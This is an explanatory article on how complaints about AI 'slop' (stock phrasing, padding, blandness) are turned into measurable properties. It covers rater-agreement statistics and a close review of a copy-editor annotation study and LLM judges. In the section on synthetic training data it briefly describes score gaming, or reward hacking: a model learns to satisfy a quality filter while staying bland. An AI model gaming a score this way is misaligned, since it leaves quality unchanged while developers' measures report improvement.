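# Measuring low-quality generated text: how complaints of slop, padding and blandness become testable properties

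## What readers mean by slop and what it takes to measure it

"Slop" is an informal, mostly contemptuous word for generic, low-value content that seems to come from generative AI. It has no agreed technical definition. People who call writing slop usually mean one or more of three things: it is full of stock phrases, it uses far more words than its content needs (padding), or it is so general that it could have come from anywhere (blandness). Researchers have tried to measure these faults, partly to compare AI models and partly to train models that write better.

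An invented answer to the question "How should I store bread?" shows all three:

> In today's fast-paced world, keeping bread fresh matters more than ever. It's not just about storage, it's about respecting the loaf. There are many factors to consider when choosing how to store bread, and the right choice will depend on a range of considerations. Some people prefer a bread box, while others swear by a bag, and both have their advantages and disadvantages. Ultimately, the best method is the one that works for you.

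The opening phrase and the "not just this, it's that" construction are stock wording. The sentence about factors and considerations is padding, since both halves mean "it depends". The whole answer is bland, because most of it would still stand if "coffee" or "tulip bulbs" replaced "bread", and it doesn't tell the person what to do with the loaf. A useful answer takes 27 words instead of 74: "Keep it in a closed box at room temperature, not in the fridge, where it goes stale faster, and freeze whatever you won't eat within three days." Part of this answer's value is that somebody could disagree with it.

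Simon Willison's *41 posts tagged “slop”*, a collection of clippings on the software developer's blog, includes complaints about both padding and blandness. In August 2025, a schoolteacher described padding in AI-made lesson slides, with "the same handful of sentences rephrased". Colin Fraser's remark from March 2025 that slop "is about collapsing to the mode", meaning the most common value, describes blandness. A Bluesky user complained in March 2026 that slop "takes more human effort to consume than it took to produce". That complaint is much harder to check from the wording because it concerns the effort of reading and producing the text.

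### How the word spread

Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025) traces "slop" from "soft mud" in the 1700s to food waste in the 1800s and then to rubbish in general. By the mid-nineteenth century, people were using it for overly sentimental literature, according to Oxford University Press' *Oxford Word of the Year* (2024). Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, searched archives of the anonymous forum 4chan and found posts from February 2010 onward that used "slop" for lazy, homogenised films and the like. The forum's users applied the word to AI-generated images once text-to-image programs such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out.

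The sense of "slop" that dictionaries now record took hold in 2024. That May, *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (Willison, 2024) picked up a tweet that compared the word with "spam". Oxford University Press measured a 332% increase during 2024 in the use of "slop" for the output of language models and shortlisted it for word of the year. Cambridge Dictionary added an AI-related sense in June 2025. Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year that December, and the American Dialect Society did the same in January 2026. By then, speakers often left the AI part unsaid and also used the word for anything of little value produced in bulk, according to *2025 Word of the Year is “slop”* (Zimmer, 2026).

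Definitions of slop differ. Merriam-Webster requires low quality and the use of AI, and usually large quantity. Cambridge requires very low quality, "especially when" AI made the content, so a person can produce slop unaided. Oxford also requires that somebody share the material "in an indiscriminate or intrusive way". Dictionary.com's entry *AI slop* covers work that is "perceived as low quality and low effort", which makes the reader's impression part of the meaning. Willison's definition omits quality and covers content that is "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". MINT Research's literature review, *AI Slop*, treats this as an unresolved split between definitions based on the content and those based on how it is shared.

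### Machine-made, recognisable, or bad

Someone who calls a text slop may mean that a machine wrote it, that it has the style people associate with machines, or that it is bad. A text can easily have some of these properties without the others. A company newsletter written in 2015 without a chatbot can be full of stock phrases and contain no news. *Measuring AI “Slop” in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) includes a news article by a human writer in which annotators marked signs of slop. A model can write up a person's sound argument in its usual style and keep the argument sound. A circular argument can be written in prose so odd that nobody would suspect a machine.

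Some readers object to content simply because a machine made it, and no measure of wording or visual style will detect that objection. Li and Banks analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments about slop from January 2023 to October 2025, most of them about images and video. They classed 35 as objections to where the content came from. In one thread, commenters liked the message of an AI-generated picture about accepting transgender children but asked for a human artist to redraw it.

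Style and quality are harder to separate, because "slop" covers both. The word can mean poorly thought-out writing that is shallow, contradictory or incoherent, a problem much older than language models. It can also mean a recognisable machine style with its own favourite words and cadences. Models have made polished prose easy to produce, so a half-formed idea now reaches readers looking as polished as a good one. Poor thought and the machine style occur together so often that a busy reader has good reason to treat the style as a warning and stop reading.

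Stock phrases warn readers of poor content only to the extent that the two occur together. If an author removes every stock phrase from a confused essay, the essay is still confused, but more people will read it to the end, and an evaluator who counts stock phrases will record an improvement. The term *surface slop* means the part of slop that one can count in the wording, such as stock phrases, repeated sentence openings and excess length. Surface slop is a nuisance and worth measuring, but a text without it can still have nothing to say.

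### The case that slop is not in the text at all

A measure that uses only the text cannot reliably identify slop as Willison defines it, because his definition also depends on how the text is shared. Suppose an analyst asks a chatbot for a summary of a quarterly report and skims it without sharing it, while a colleague gets an identical summary and emails it unread to forty people. Only the emailed copy is slop by Willison's definition, but the measure must give both copies the same score, so it will be wrong about one of them.

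Richard Jean So and Hoyt Long have built a general theory on this kind of observation. According to the research notes in fg-zettelkasten's *The social and cultural life of artificial intelligence (AI) slop* (2026), they use "slop" to mean a social condition rather than a class of objects. In this condition, AI content is so common and so competent on the surface that the signs people once used to judge quality and credibility no longer work. Whether a given piece is valuable or harmful depends on who makes it, who engages with it and why. They therefore think it is a mistake to treat synthetic content as pollution and filter it out. They would rather interview content-farm workers in Kenya, India, Vietnam and the Philippines, or study how people use LinkedIn's "mark as AI slop" button.

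Clean grammar and orderly structure used to be decent evidence that someone had taken trouble over a text. If their diagnosis is right and readers can no longer rely on that evidence, a score based on grammar and structure is unreliable too.

The law professors Jessica Silbey and Woodrow Hartzog reach a similar view from a policy perspective. Their draft article, whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *AI Slop*, proposes a provisional three-part test: "negligible exertion, asymmetrical imposition, and domain degradation". That is, the sender made little effort, the recipient has to do the work the sender skipped, and output of this kind tends to damage the field where it appears. Each part is a matter of degree, so a work can be more or less sloppy.

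That list leaves out quality on purpose. HaystackID, a legal-technology firm that published a detailed account of the draft, explains that a quality test would reject every clumsy first draft and accept the polished report that nobody stands behind. Its example of a case that passes is automated earthquake alerts, which take almost no effort and whose recipients are harmed by any errors, but which improve public warning. Its example of a case that fails comes from curl, a widely used open-source software project that paid rewards for reports of security flaws. The share of reports that were valid fell from above 15% to below 5% in 2025, and volunteers had to check them all. The project ended the rewards in January 2026. Its founder blamed AI-generated reports, though his figures don't separate those from other poor reports.

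So and Long had earlier written a less hostile account with seven co-authors. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2025) argues that slop meets a demand for content too specialised for anyone to produce by hand, and that critics may come to value it as they came to value some kitsch. Kommers and colleagues doubt that any definition will cleanly separate slop from everything else, so they offer three features that typical cases share: superficial competence, far less effort than the work would take without AI, and suitability for mass production. Readers can detect only the first from the text, and only partly, by looking past the surface. Kommers and colleagues acknowledge the reader's role when they write that both formal features and human judgments constitute slop.

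In *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026) replied that this account relies too heavily on individual preference. Its main example is a child who generates a video of their father dancing in his underwear. Nishal and colleagues point out that the video has an audience of one and a clear joke, so it fits neither the mass production nor the lack of intent that Kommers and colleagues treat as typical of slop. They would judge slop by its effects on communities and on the conditions under which people make and share culture. Their objection also applies to the usual way of validating a measure of writing, which is to compare it with readers' ratings. Those ratings are individual preferences, so readers could each be content with the text they rated while writing as a whole gets worse.

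Text alone gives only partial evidence of Silbey and Hartzog's three parts of slop. Exertion concerns how a text was produced, so the wording offers only circumstantial evidence of it. A made-up reference suggests that nobody checked the text, but a text without one may be just as unchecked. Imposition is partly visible, because repetition, length and errors all add to the recipient's work, but a researcher can't tell from the wording whether the recipient asked for the text. Domain degradation involves thousands of texts over years, so a researcher can get closer to measuring it by comparing many outputs with one another than by scoring them one at a time.

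No score computed from a single text can establish that the text is slop in the contextual sense. Such a score can measure something narrower, such as redundancy or stock phrasing, and should be named for what it measures. The text still matters, though. Shaib and colleagues found that yes-or-no verdicts on slop vary from person to person, but that qualities such as coherence and relevance help explain them. Annotators who read passages in the same setting, for the same task, have little besides the text to go on, and what they find there affects their verdicts.

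### From a complaint to a number

In measurement theory, a *construct* is a quality one wants to measure but cannot observe directly, such as padding. An *operationalization* is a rule that turns the construct into something countable. One might operationalize padding as the number of words in a text, or as the share of words an editor can delete without losing a fact. *Reliability* is how closely repeated or independent measurements agree. *Validity* is how well a measure captures the construct it is named after.

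A more reliable measure can be less valid. Word count is almost perfectly reliable, because two programs that count words in the same way will always agree. But as a measure of padding, it would rate every long text as padded, even one in which every sentence is needed. The words an editor deletes are closer to what readers mean by padding, but two editors will delete different words. People are often tempted to use the more reliable measure, such as word count, and still call it a measure of padding.

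A measure also lacks validity when it tracks something related to the construct rather than the construct itself. Suppose a researcher builds a "slop score" from words that are more common in machine text than in human text. Even if the score separates the two sources very well, it measures machine authorship or machine style, and may not measure quality. To find out whether it does, the researcher needs quality judgments of texts from both sources.

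These distinctions matter because developers use measures of writing to train AI models. A *reward model* predicts which text people prefer. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the reward model to score that answer higher. They then use its scores to train another model, which learns to write whatever scores well.

An *LLM judge* does a similar job without special training. It is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, instructed to score or compare texts in place of a human reader. The instructions often include a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. A judge costs far less than a panel of readers and can process thousands of texts overnight. Its results still need checking against human judgments, because a model may give high scores to the style that readers are tired of.

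*Synthetic training data* is text that one model generates and developers use to train another. Developers usually filter the text first, and that filter is a measure of quality. The next model learns from any bland text the filter lets through. If the filter only removes phrases on a list, the model may learn to be bland in other words. This resembles *score gaming*, also called reward hacking, in which a score changes but the quality it is meant to measure does not.

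### Agreement beyond chance

Most attempts to validate a measure of slop begin with people who read texts and label them. If the labels are little better than noise, there is nothing stable for the measure to match. The simplest check is the share of texts on which two raters agree, but raters will agree on some texts by luck. Chance-corrected statistics subtract the luck:

agreement beyond chance = (P − C) / (1 − C)

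Here P is the observed share of agreement and C is the share expected by chance. A result of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, and AC1, from the statistician Kilem Gwet, both have this form and differ only in how they estimate C. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of texts that the first and second raters flag as slop, and let *q* be their average.

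- For kappa, C = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).
- For AC1, C = 2*q*(1 − *q*).

Suppose two raters read 100 marketing emails. Both flag the same 14 as slop, neither flags 42, and they disagree on 44. Another two raters read 100 encyclopaedia entries. Both flag 1 entry, neither flags 91, and they disagree on 8. If each rater flags half of the texts their pair disagrees on, each email rater flags 14 + 22 = 36 texts and each encyclopaedia rater flags 1 + 4 = 5.

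| | Marketing emails | Encyclopaedia entries |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement, P | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Share flagged by each rater | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| C for kappa | 0.36² + 0.64² = 0.539 | 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.021 / 0.461 ≈ 0.05 | 0.015 / 0.095 ≈ 0.16 |
| C for AC1 | 2 × 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.461 | 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.099 / 0.539 ≈ 0.18 | 0.825 / 0.905 ≈ 0.91 |

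Kappa and AC1 are both low for the emails, and the raters don't share an idea of slop. For the encyclopaedia entries, kappa is still poor but AC1 is excellent, even though both are computed from the same 100 pairs of labels.

The gap arises because the two formulas model guessing differently. Cohen's formula calculates how often raters would agree if they assigned every label at random, each at their own usual rate. Two people who flag 5 entries in 100 at random will agree about 90.5% of the time, nearly always because neither flagged the entry, so an observed 92% is barely above chance. Gwet's formula rests on the assumptions that raters guess only on hard cases and that a lopsided set of labels means few cases were hard. It estimates the share of guesses as 4*q*(1 − *q*), which is 19% for the encyclopaedia entries. Guesses are assumed to agree half the time, so the estimate of chance agreement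 is 9.5%. When both raters flag at the same rate, the two estimates of chance agreement always add up to 100%. They are equal when the raters flag half the texts and move apart as the label becomes rare or very common.

A slop researcher is likely to care whether raters flag the same texts, which neither number measures directly. Both raters flagged 1 of the 9 encyclopaedia entries that either of them flagged. For emails, both flagged 14 of the 58 that either flagged. By that count, the encyclopaedia raters, with an AC1 of 0.91, agree less about which texts are slop than the email raters, with an AC1 of 0.18. The higher AC1 reflects agreement that most encyclopaedia entries are fine.

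Kappa can also rise when raters' standards are further apart. If one email rater had made all 44 of the disputed flags, so that one flagged 58 emails and the other 14, kappa would rise from 0.05 to about 0.21, while AC1 would not change. Readers can see these effects when a study reports the raw counts.

### Ranking slop above the rest

Many measures give a score instead of a yes or no. The usual statistic for evaluating them is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen text that readers called slop scores higher than a randomly chosen text that they didn't, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that every slop text scores higher than every other text, 0.5 means that the measure does no better than chance, and anything below 0.5 means that slop tends to score lower.

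Suppose three slop texts score 9, 6 and 4, and three other texts score 7, 3 and 2. Comparing each slop text with each of the others gives nine pairs. The slop text with 9 scores higher in all three of its pairs, and the ones with 6 and 4 each score higher in two, falling below only the 7. Slop therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, which is an AUROC of about 0.78.

AUROC measures only ranking, so it doesn't depend on the cutoff or on how common slop is, but a filter's results depend on both. If 50 of 1,000 texts are slop, a filter that catches 80% of the slop and wrongly flags 10% of the rest removes 40 slop texts and 95 good ones. A measure with a respectable AUROC can give results like this whenever slop is rare. Calculating AUROC also requires treating the readers' labels as correct. If those labels came from raters like the pair who read the marketing emails, even a high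 AUROC shows mainly that the measure can reproduce one set of disputed judgments.

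## How copy-editors marked slop in news articles and search answers

For their paper *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (September 2025, last revised October 2026), Chantal Shaib, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Diego Garcia-Olano and Byron Wallace asked experts what they meant by slop, turned the answers into a list of faults, and had professional copy-editors look for those faults in news articles and search answers. The editors often marked the same passages as bad but hardly agreed on which texts were slop. Neither simple statistics nor language models could reproduce their verdicts well.

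### From 19 definitions to seven codes

Shaib and colleagues surveyed 19 people: six from natural language processing (the branch of computing that deals with human language), five writers, three machine-learning specialists, two engineers, two linguists and a philosopher. The respondents defined slop in their own words, listed its characteristics and said whether they considered all AI-generated text slop. One described human slop as generic and wordy, like "excessive marketing copy", but wouldn't apply the word to a first draft. This respondent objected to the "brazen publishing" of something that wastes a reader's time.

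The researchers then sorted the recurring complaints in the answers into named categories, or codes. They arrived at 11 codes under three themes and merged these into seven. The codes cover only what an editor can find in a text, so they leave out the part of slop that depends on how people publish and share it.

The first theme, information utility, is about whether a text gives the reader anything useful. Information quality covers accuracy and balance, and style quality covers the writing itself. In the table below, the examples for relevance, factuality, structure and tone are passages that all three editors marked. The other three examples come from the guide the editors used.

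| Theme | Code | Fault | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information utility | Density | Many words that convey little | "In today's fast-paced modern world of cutting-edge technology and innovation" |
| Information utility | Relevance | Material that doesn't serve the task or the rest of the text | A digression on how Roman physicians treated injured gladiators and soldiers |
| Information quality | Factuality | False, invented or misleading claims | A remark about "adding steroids to our weather", wrongly credited to a real climate scientist |
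| Information quality | Bias | One-sidedness, or no viewpoint where the text needs one | "The economic policy changes of 2023 were universally beneficial" |
| Style quality | Structure | Repetition and formulaic patterns | An article that announces a "secret" code near the sell-by date, then announces it again |
| Style quality | Coherence | Sentences or ideas that don't connect | "Polar bears are mammals. Ice cream melts in warm weather." |
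| Style quality | Tone | Awkward, wordy, jargon-filled or unsuitable language | The word "witch" described as "not merely a word but an archetype" |

Some of the boundaries are hard to apply, and padding, for instance, falls under two codes. The guide uses the "fast-paced modern world" sentence as an example of low density. Its example of verbosity, which the researchers merged into tone, begins "The consumption of the aforementioned beverage" and could say "I enjoyed the coffee". Two editors could therefore dislike a sentence for the same reason and still give it different codes. Bias covers two opposite faults, so an editor can use it both for a film review that offers no opinion and for a policy report that offers too much.

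### How the editors worked

The 150 news articles came from a collection that Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) built for *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, to test whether people can recognise machine-written text. The collection pairs articles of under 1,000 words from eight American publications, such as the Associated Press and National Geographic, with counterparts that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro wrote from the title, subtitle, publication and target length. Five people who often used language models for writing judged all 300 articles. Whether a machine wrote a text is a question with a correct answer, and their majority vote was wrong on only one article, though one of the five failed to recognise nearly all the articles by o1-pro.

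The 100 search answers were based on MS MARCO, a dataset of search queries and web passages. Shaib and colleagues gave four models a query and some possibly relevant sources, and asked for an answer. Three of the models were fairly small and had downloadable weights (OLMo-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-27B), and the fourth was GPT-4o-mini.

Three copy-editors marked the texts. All were native English speakers from North America with 15 to 30 years of professional experience. They first completed calibration rounds meant to give them a shared understanding of the codes. Then they read each text through, answered yes or no to whether it was slop, highlighted the bad passages, or *spans*, and gave each span one or more codes. They also rated how annoying each problem was, from 1 (needs a complete rewrite) to 5 (a minor issue).

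The guide told editors that a text isn't slop merely because a machine wrote it, and that a text can contain sloppy passages without being slop overall. It was less clear about when to highlight passages. One step seems to limit highlighting to texts the editor had judged to be slop, but a note below it allows highlighting in other texts too. The editors evidently highlighted passages in both kinds of text. They called about a third of the news articles slop, but marked an average of 12.6 spans per article (editor A3), 5.9 (A1) and 3.7 (A2). The final count was 1,712 spans, of which only 192 were in the search answers.

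### Agreement on passages and on verdicts

The researchers compared the editors two at a time, using different statistics for spans and verdicts.

| What each pair judged | Statistic | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which passages were bad | Span precision | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Which texts were slop | Cohen's kappa | −0.12 | 0.11 |
| Which texts were slop | Gwet's AC1 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
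| Which news articles were slop | Cohen's kappa | −0.15 | 0.29 |
| Which news articles were slop | Gwet's AC1 | 0.12 | 0.42 |

Later papers tend to quote the news-only figures in the last two rows, because an earlier version of the study reported them. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026), which compares how often different models write in stock ways, cites them without mentioning that they cover only news. For news articles and search answers together, the copy-editors agreed on the slop label about as often as they would have by chance.

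The contrast between agreement on the codes and agreement on the slop label is partly real, because marking a passage and calling a whole text slop are separate decisions, and the second requires a threshold. Two editors might object to the same three sentences in an article, and one might still consider it publishable. The results for A1 and A2 fit this explanation. They agreed more than either other pair on all seven codes by AC1, and on five by kappa. Yet on news articles they agreed least about the slop label, with a kappa of −0.15. A1 and A3 agreed much less about the codes but most about the label, with a kappa of 0.29. In meetings to discuss their differences, the editors attributed them to editing style.

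The rest of the contrast comes from the statistics. Span precision is the share of the characters marked by one editor that another editor also marked. Suppose one editor marks 50 characters, all within a 200-character passage marked by a colleague. Precision is 1 for the editor with the shorter mark and 0.25 for the editor with the longer one. A3 marked about 219 tokens (words or parts of words) per news article and A2 about 52, so even if all of A2's marks fell inside A3's, they would cover less than a quarter of what A3 marked.

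The calculation also raises the result in two ways. It counts a text that neither editor marked as perfect agreement, with a precision of 1, and it doesn't correct for chance, although an editor who highlights large parts of an article will cover some of a colleague's marks by accident. A precision of 0.64 therefore can't be compared directly with a kappa of 0.11, and the gap between them overstates how much better the editors agreed on passages.

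Chakrabarty had used span precision before, in work with Philippe Laban and Chien-Sheng Wu. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), three trained creative writers edited the same 50 machine-written paragraphs, and their average span precision was 0.57. They also disagreed about what was wrong with passages they had all picked out. Two of them selected a phrase about numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One called it a cliché and the other called it unnecessary exposition, though both labels can easily apply.

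Correcting span agreement for chance is difficult because there is no fixed list of passages that the editors could have marked but didn't. *BAIT* (2026), a study of wording in news that may trigger readers' cognitive biases, gives this reason for reporting F1 instead, which combines precision with recall, the share of the other person's marks that one recovers. Two annotators looked for nine such triggers in 50 articles and reached an average F1 of 0.50 on spans and an average kappa of 0.53 on whether an article contained each trigger. People can thus agree fairly well on whether a news article contains a particular thing. For the slop label, the editors also had to decide how much all the faults mattered together.

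### Agreement on the seven codes

Agreement varied widely by code. In Shaib and colleagues' main results, AC1 was 0.75 for factuality, 0.55 for density and 0.15 for structure. The pair-by-pair results in the appendix cast doubt on whether these figures show that editors recognise factual errors and padding but not repetition.

For each pair and code, the appendix gives kappa, AC1 and a prevalence, which appears to be the share of texts on which at least one of the two editors used the code. All the prevalences are multiples of 1/55, so the comparison seems to rest on 55 texts that all three editors marked. It is possible to work backwards from these figures to approximate counts:

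- **Density, A1 and A2.** AC1 is 0.94, close to perfect. But at least one of them used the code on 4 of the 55 texts, and both used it on only 1.
- **Factuality, A1 and A2.** AC1 is 0.83. At least one used the code on 12 texts, and both used it on 5, which is the best overlap of the three examples here in proportion.
- **Structure, A1 and A3.** AC1 is −0.15, worse than chance. At least one used the code on 40 texts, and both used it on about 8.

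The high values for density and factuality therefore largely reflect texts in which neither editor saw a problem. Factuality has kappas of only 0.01 and 0.02 for the two pairs that include A3. Structure scores badly partly because A3 used that label so often. Repetition is easy to count, but editors can disagree about how much of it is a fault.

The appendix also seems to contain two misprints. For factuality, it lists an AC1 of 0.17 for A1 and A3 and 0.30 for A2 and A3. These pairs could have disagreed on at most 14 and 13 of the 55 texts, respectively, so AC1 must be at least 0.67 for both. Recalculating from the prevalences and kappas gives about 0.7 for each pair, which brings the average across all three pairs to the 0.75 reported in the main results.

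Editors could also put several codes on one span, which changes how often they agree by chance. Marchal, Scholman and colleagues (2022), in *Establishing Annotation Quality in Multi-label Annotations*, show that different ways of handling multiple labels give different estimates of agreement, and propose using simulation to estimate chance agreement separately for each. For the news articles, Shaib and colleagues report a chance-corrected alpha that gives partial credit when two sets of codes overlap. Alpha was 0.45 for information quality and 0.34 for each of the other themes. These values are modest, but clearly better than the agreement on the slop label.

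### Which faults went with a slop verdict

Editors with different thresholds for slop might still be influenced by the same faults. Shaib and colleagues tested this with regressions, which estimate how strongly each code is associated with the verdict while holding the others constant. Across all the texts, all seven codes were associated with a higher chance of a slop verdict. Relevance had the largest coefficient, at 0.06, followed by density and tone at 0.05 each.

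In news articles, the codes for tone, relevance, density, coherence and bias predicted a slop verdict. In search answers, the codes for factuality and structure did. This is probably because someone who looks up a fact wants it to be right and easy to find, and an answer of a few sentences has little room for digressions. A newspaper reader has to get through several hundred words, so padding and a flat voice are more of a burden.

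The difference between news articles and search answers could also come from the models that wrote them. The machine-written news came from leading commercial models, while three quarters of the models that wrote the search answers were much smaller. Small models make more factual mistakes, which gives editors more errors to penalise. No model wrote both kinds of text, so the study can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the kind of text.

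The regressions also show less about the meaning of slop than they seem to. The guide defined slop for the editors as low-quality AI text that is some combination of generic, wordy, inaccurate, irrelevant and of little value. Editors who followed this definition would produce a link between the codes and the verdict, whatever they had previously meant by the word. They also gave the verdict first, so some may have looked harder for faults in texts they had just called slop. The link is good evidence that the editors used the guide consistently enough for the codes to carry information about the verdict, but weaker evidence that the seven codes capture what readers in general object to.

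Separate regressions for each editor on the news articles again show disagreement. Density, relevance, factuality and bias all predicted A1's verdicts, while only density predicted A2's. No code reliably predicted the verdicts of A3, who marked the most. The researchers conclude that the editors agree that verbosity is a core sign of slop, but only the results for A1 and A2 support that.

### Automatic measures

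If the codes explain part of the verdict, a program that measures them might predict it. Shaib and colleagues matched the codes with existing measures where they could. They detected repetition by compressing the text, since repetitive text shrinks more. They measured verbosity by length, word complexity by readability formulas that estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs, and density by statistics on how predictable the words are to a language model. They measured bias as the share of words that a dictionary lists as subjective, which is an awkward fit because the bias code covers both too much opinion and too little.

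They found no reliable automatic measure for relevance, coherence or tone, three of the five codes that predicted whether the editors would judge a news article to be slop. A score built from the available measures therefore omits much of what seems to have mattered to the editors.

The researchers also tried features from *stylometry*, the statistical study of writing style. The lexical features included the proportion of words that occur only once, the distribution of word lengths and the rate of each punctuation mark. The syntactic features included the mix of parts of speech, the depth of each sentence's grammatical tree and the share of passive constructions. The researchers trained simple classifiers on each set to separate slop from the rest.

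Syntax features alone did best, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68, where guessing would give 0.5. This ranking is not entirely clear, because captions in the appendix describe the standard measures as best for news and mention a wide margin of error for syntax on search answers. A reward model trained on writing quality also matched the copy-editors' judgments only partly.

Syntax helps identify slop even though it has no direct connection with accuracy or relevance. Sentence structure may be part of what the editors disliked. It may also indicate which model wrote a text, and some models wrote worse than others. The result doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and a classifier that relied on differences between models would probably fail on a new one.

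### Language models as judges

Judging relevance and coherence requires understanding the text, so a language model might do better than a formula. Shaib and colleagues gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini the editors' full guide and asked for a yes-or-no verdict on each text.

| Judge | Share of texts called slop | Kappa with the editors | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8% | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
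| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| o3-mini | 7% | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

The editors labelled about 34% of texts as slop, and all three models labelled far fewer. GPT-5 found only 12% of the texts that the editors had labelled as slop. The editors agreed with 38% of GPT-5's slop labels, which is hardly better than the 34% or so expected if it had picked texts at random.

The models' kappas are low, but so are the editors' kappas with one another, which ranged from −0.12 to 0.11. *BAIT* treats agreement between its human annotators as the practical ceiling for a model. By that standard, these three models predicted a copy-editor's verdict about as well as another copy-editor would. The models differed clearly from the editors in how rarely they answered yes.

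The models did worse at finding the bad passages. Working from the guide alone, GPT-5 had a precision of 0.14 and a recall of 0.11 in the results table, but 0.08 and 0.12 in the text, without explanation. Most of what it highlighted was text the editors had not marked. Adding five worked examples to the prompt made no real difference, and GPT-5 still chose mostly the same passages. A small model, Qwen-7B, did better after training on the editors' spans and on similar edits by creative writers. The table gives it a precision of 0.32 and a recall of 0.30, though the text gives the recall as 0.22.

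The models also flagged a narrower range of faults than the copy-editors did. When o3-mini explained its choices, it overwhelmingly cited density and seldom mentioned coherence, tone, bias, relevance or factuality. A developer who used it to filter text would mostly remove what it labels as padding.

GPT-5 no longer seemed lenient when the researchers asked it about one code at a time. It returned passages for density in every article, whereas the editors had marked density in 32% of them, and it returned passages for relevance and bias in 91%. The most common phrases in its explanations included "the article stays focused" and "no clear factual inaccuracies", so it seems to have sometimes quoted a passage to say that it was fine. A program that only counted passages would record these as faults too.

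### How far the results reach

The results show that experienced professionals can disagree about slop even when they use the same guide. But with only three editors, we can't tell how common each kind of disagreement is, or whether A3 is typical. All three had similar careers, and a copy-editor's job is to find faults that other readers might not notice or mind.

The kappas are also imprecise because few texts were shared. If the slop verdicts were compared on the same 55 texts as the codes, each kappa has a margin of error of about ±0.3. Good agreement, with a kappa of 0.6 or more, is then very unlikely, but there could be modest agreement or none. The difference between −0.12 and 0.11 means little, and the ranking of the pairs on news may mean little too, since only 44 of those texts seem to have been shared.

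The texts are also dated. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro were among the best models of 2024, but several generations have followed them, and habits of wording have changed. When Roongta and colleagues tested 18 newer models on everyday writing tasks, the typical model used "delve" and "tapestry", two words once notorious as signs of ChatGPT, no more often than people did in texts from before ChatGPT. An editor can still check a 2026 model's output for irrelevance or incoherence, but these faults could occur at quite different rates than the three editors found, and different faults could lead an editor to call a text slop.

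## Why readers disagree about the same text

The copy-editors in Shaib and colleagues' study agreed on the slop label about as often as they would have by chance. Such disagreement can be noise, because readers are partly guessing and might answer differently next week. It can also come from a lack of training or experience, or from readers who notice the same things in a text but want something different from it. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of guessing, and training helps inexperienced readers, but neither will resolve differences in taste.

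### Shared judgments among noisy answers

If readers only guessed, no text would do much better than any other once enough people had judged it. An experiment with many judges and few texts can test this. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026), 21 people with access to a chatbot wrote short opinion pieces for and against remote work. Twelve of them saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their submissions, and nine did not. 251 judges compared pairs of texts, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and picked the one "written by a human". The judges didn't know that both writers had access to a chatbot.

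Judges picked the warned writer's text in 54.13% of 1,999 comparisons, a small effect given that guessing would produce 50%. Tabach reports a p-value of 0.0002, but the calculation treats the answers as independent, even though they come from 251 judges comparing only 41 texts. One warned writer never sent the chatbot a message, and judges picked that person's two texts 72% and 76% of the time. Without those texts, the preference falls to 52.1% and the p-value, calculated the same way, rises to about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

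Tabach also compared the texts themselves, measuring overlap with the chatbot's replies, variety of vocabulary, the average and variation of sentence length, and the rates of first-person pronouns, hedging words and contractions. None of these measures separated the two groups, and Tabach concludes that the judges noticed something they don't capture. But 21 writers are too few for a statistical test, so a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. The median overlap with the chatbot was 0.953 for warned writers and 0.978 for the others, where 1 means a straight copy. Several warned writers wrote their own text, which would hardly change the median, and the judges may simply have recognised some of that text as human.

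The experiment doesn't show that people can detect AI writing, because no pair was designed to compare a human text with a machine text. It also doesn't show that the warning caused the preference, because Tabach assigned writers alternately by ID number and some of them dropped out.

The text that judges picked most often won 78 of its 102 comparisons, and the one picked least often won 34 of 114. Guessing would almost never produce results that lopsided, so the judges must have partly shared an idea of what human writing looks like. Haste explains some of the inconsistency in their choices. The survey made judges wait 10 seconds before choosing, and the quickest quarter of answers, given in under 10.6 seconds, were close to chance. In the slower three quarters, judges preferred the warned writers 55% to 57% of the time.

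In some votes, readers' judgments have much less in common. Roongta and colleagues ran a public vote on slop, and its results are barely distinguishable from those expected if the models were equally sloppy.

### What experience changes

Most people are bad at telling machine text from human text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) reviews earlier research, including six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged self-descriptions and were right 50% to 52% of the time. Other untrained readers couldn't distinguish the output of GPT-3, a 2020 model, from human writing, and training raised their accuracy only to about 55%. With poetry, readers did worse than chance, at 46.6%, and rated the machine's poems higher for rhythm and beauty. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024), over 1,000 people tried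 to pick out bots in discussion threads. They also did poorly, though machine-written posts could still make them uneasy.

The frequent chatbot users in Russell and colleagues' study did far better, and their majority vote was almost always right. Everyday use seems to teach people things that a short training session doesn't. But differences in study design probably explain part of the gap. A news article contains more evidence than a few lines of self-description, and a majority vote of five cancels out many individual mistakes.

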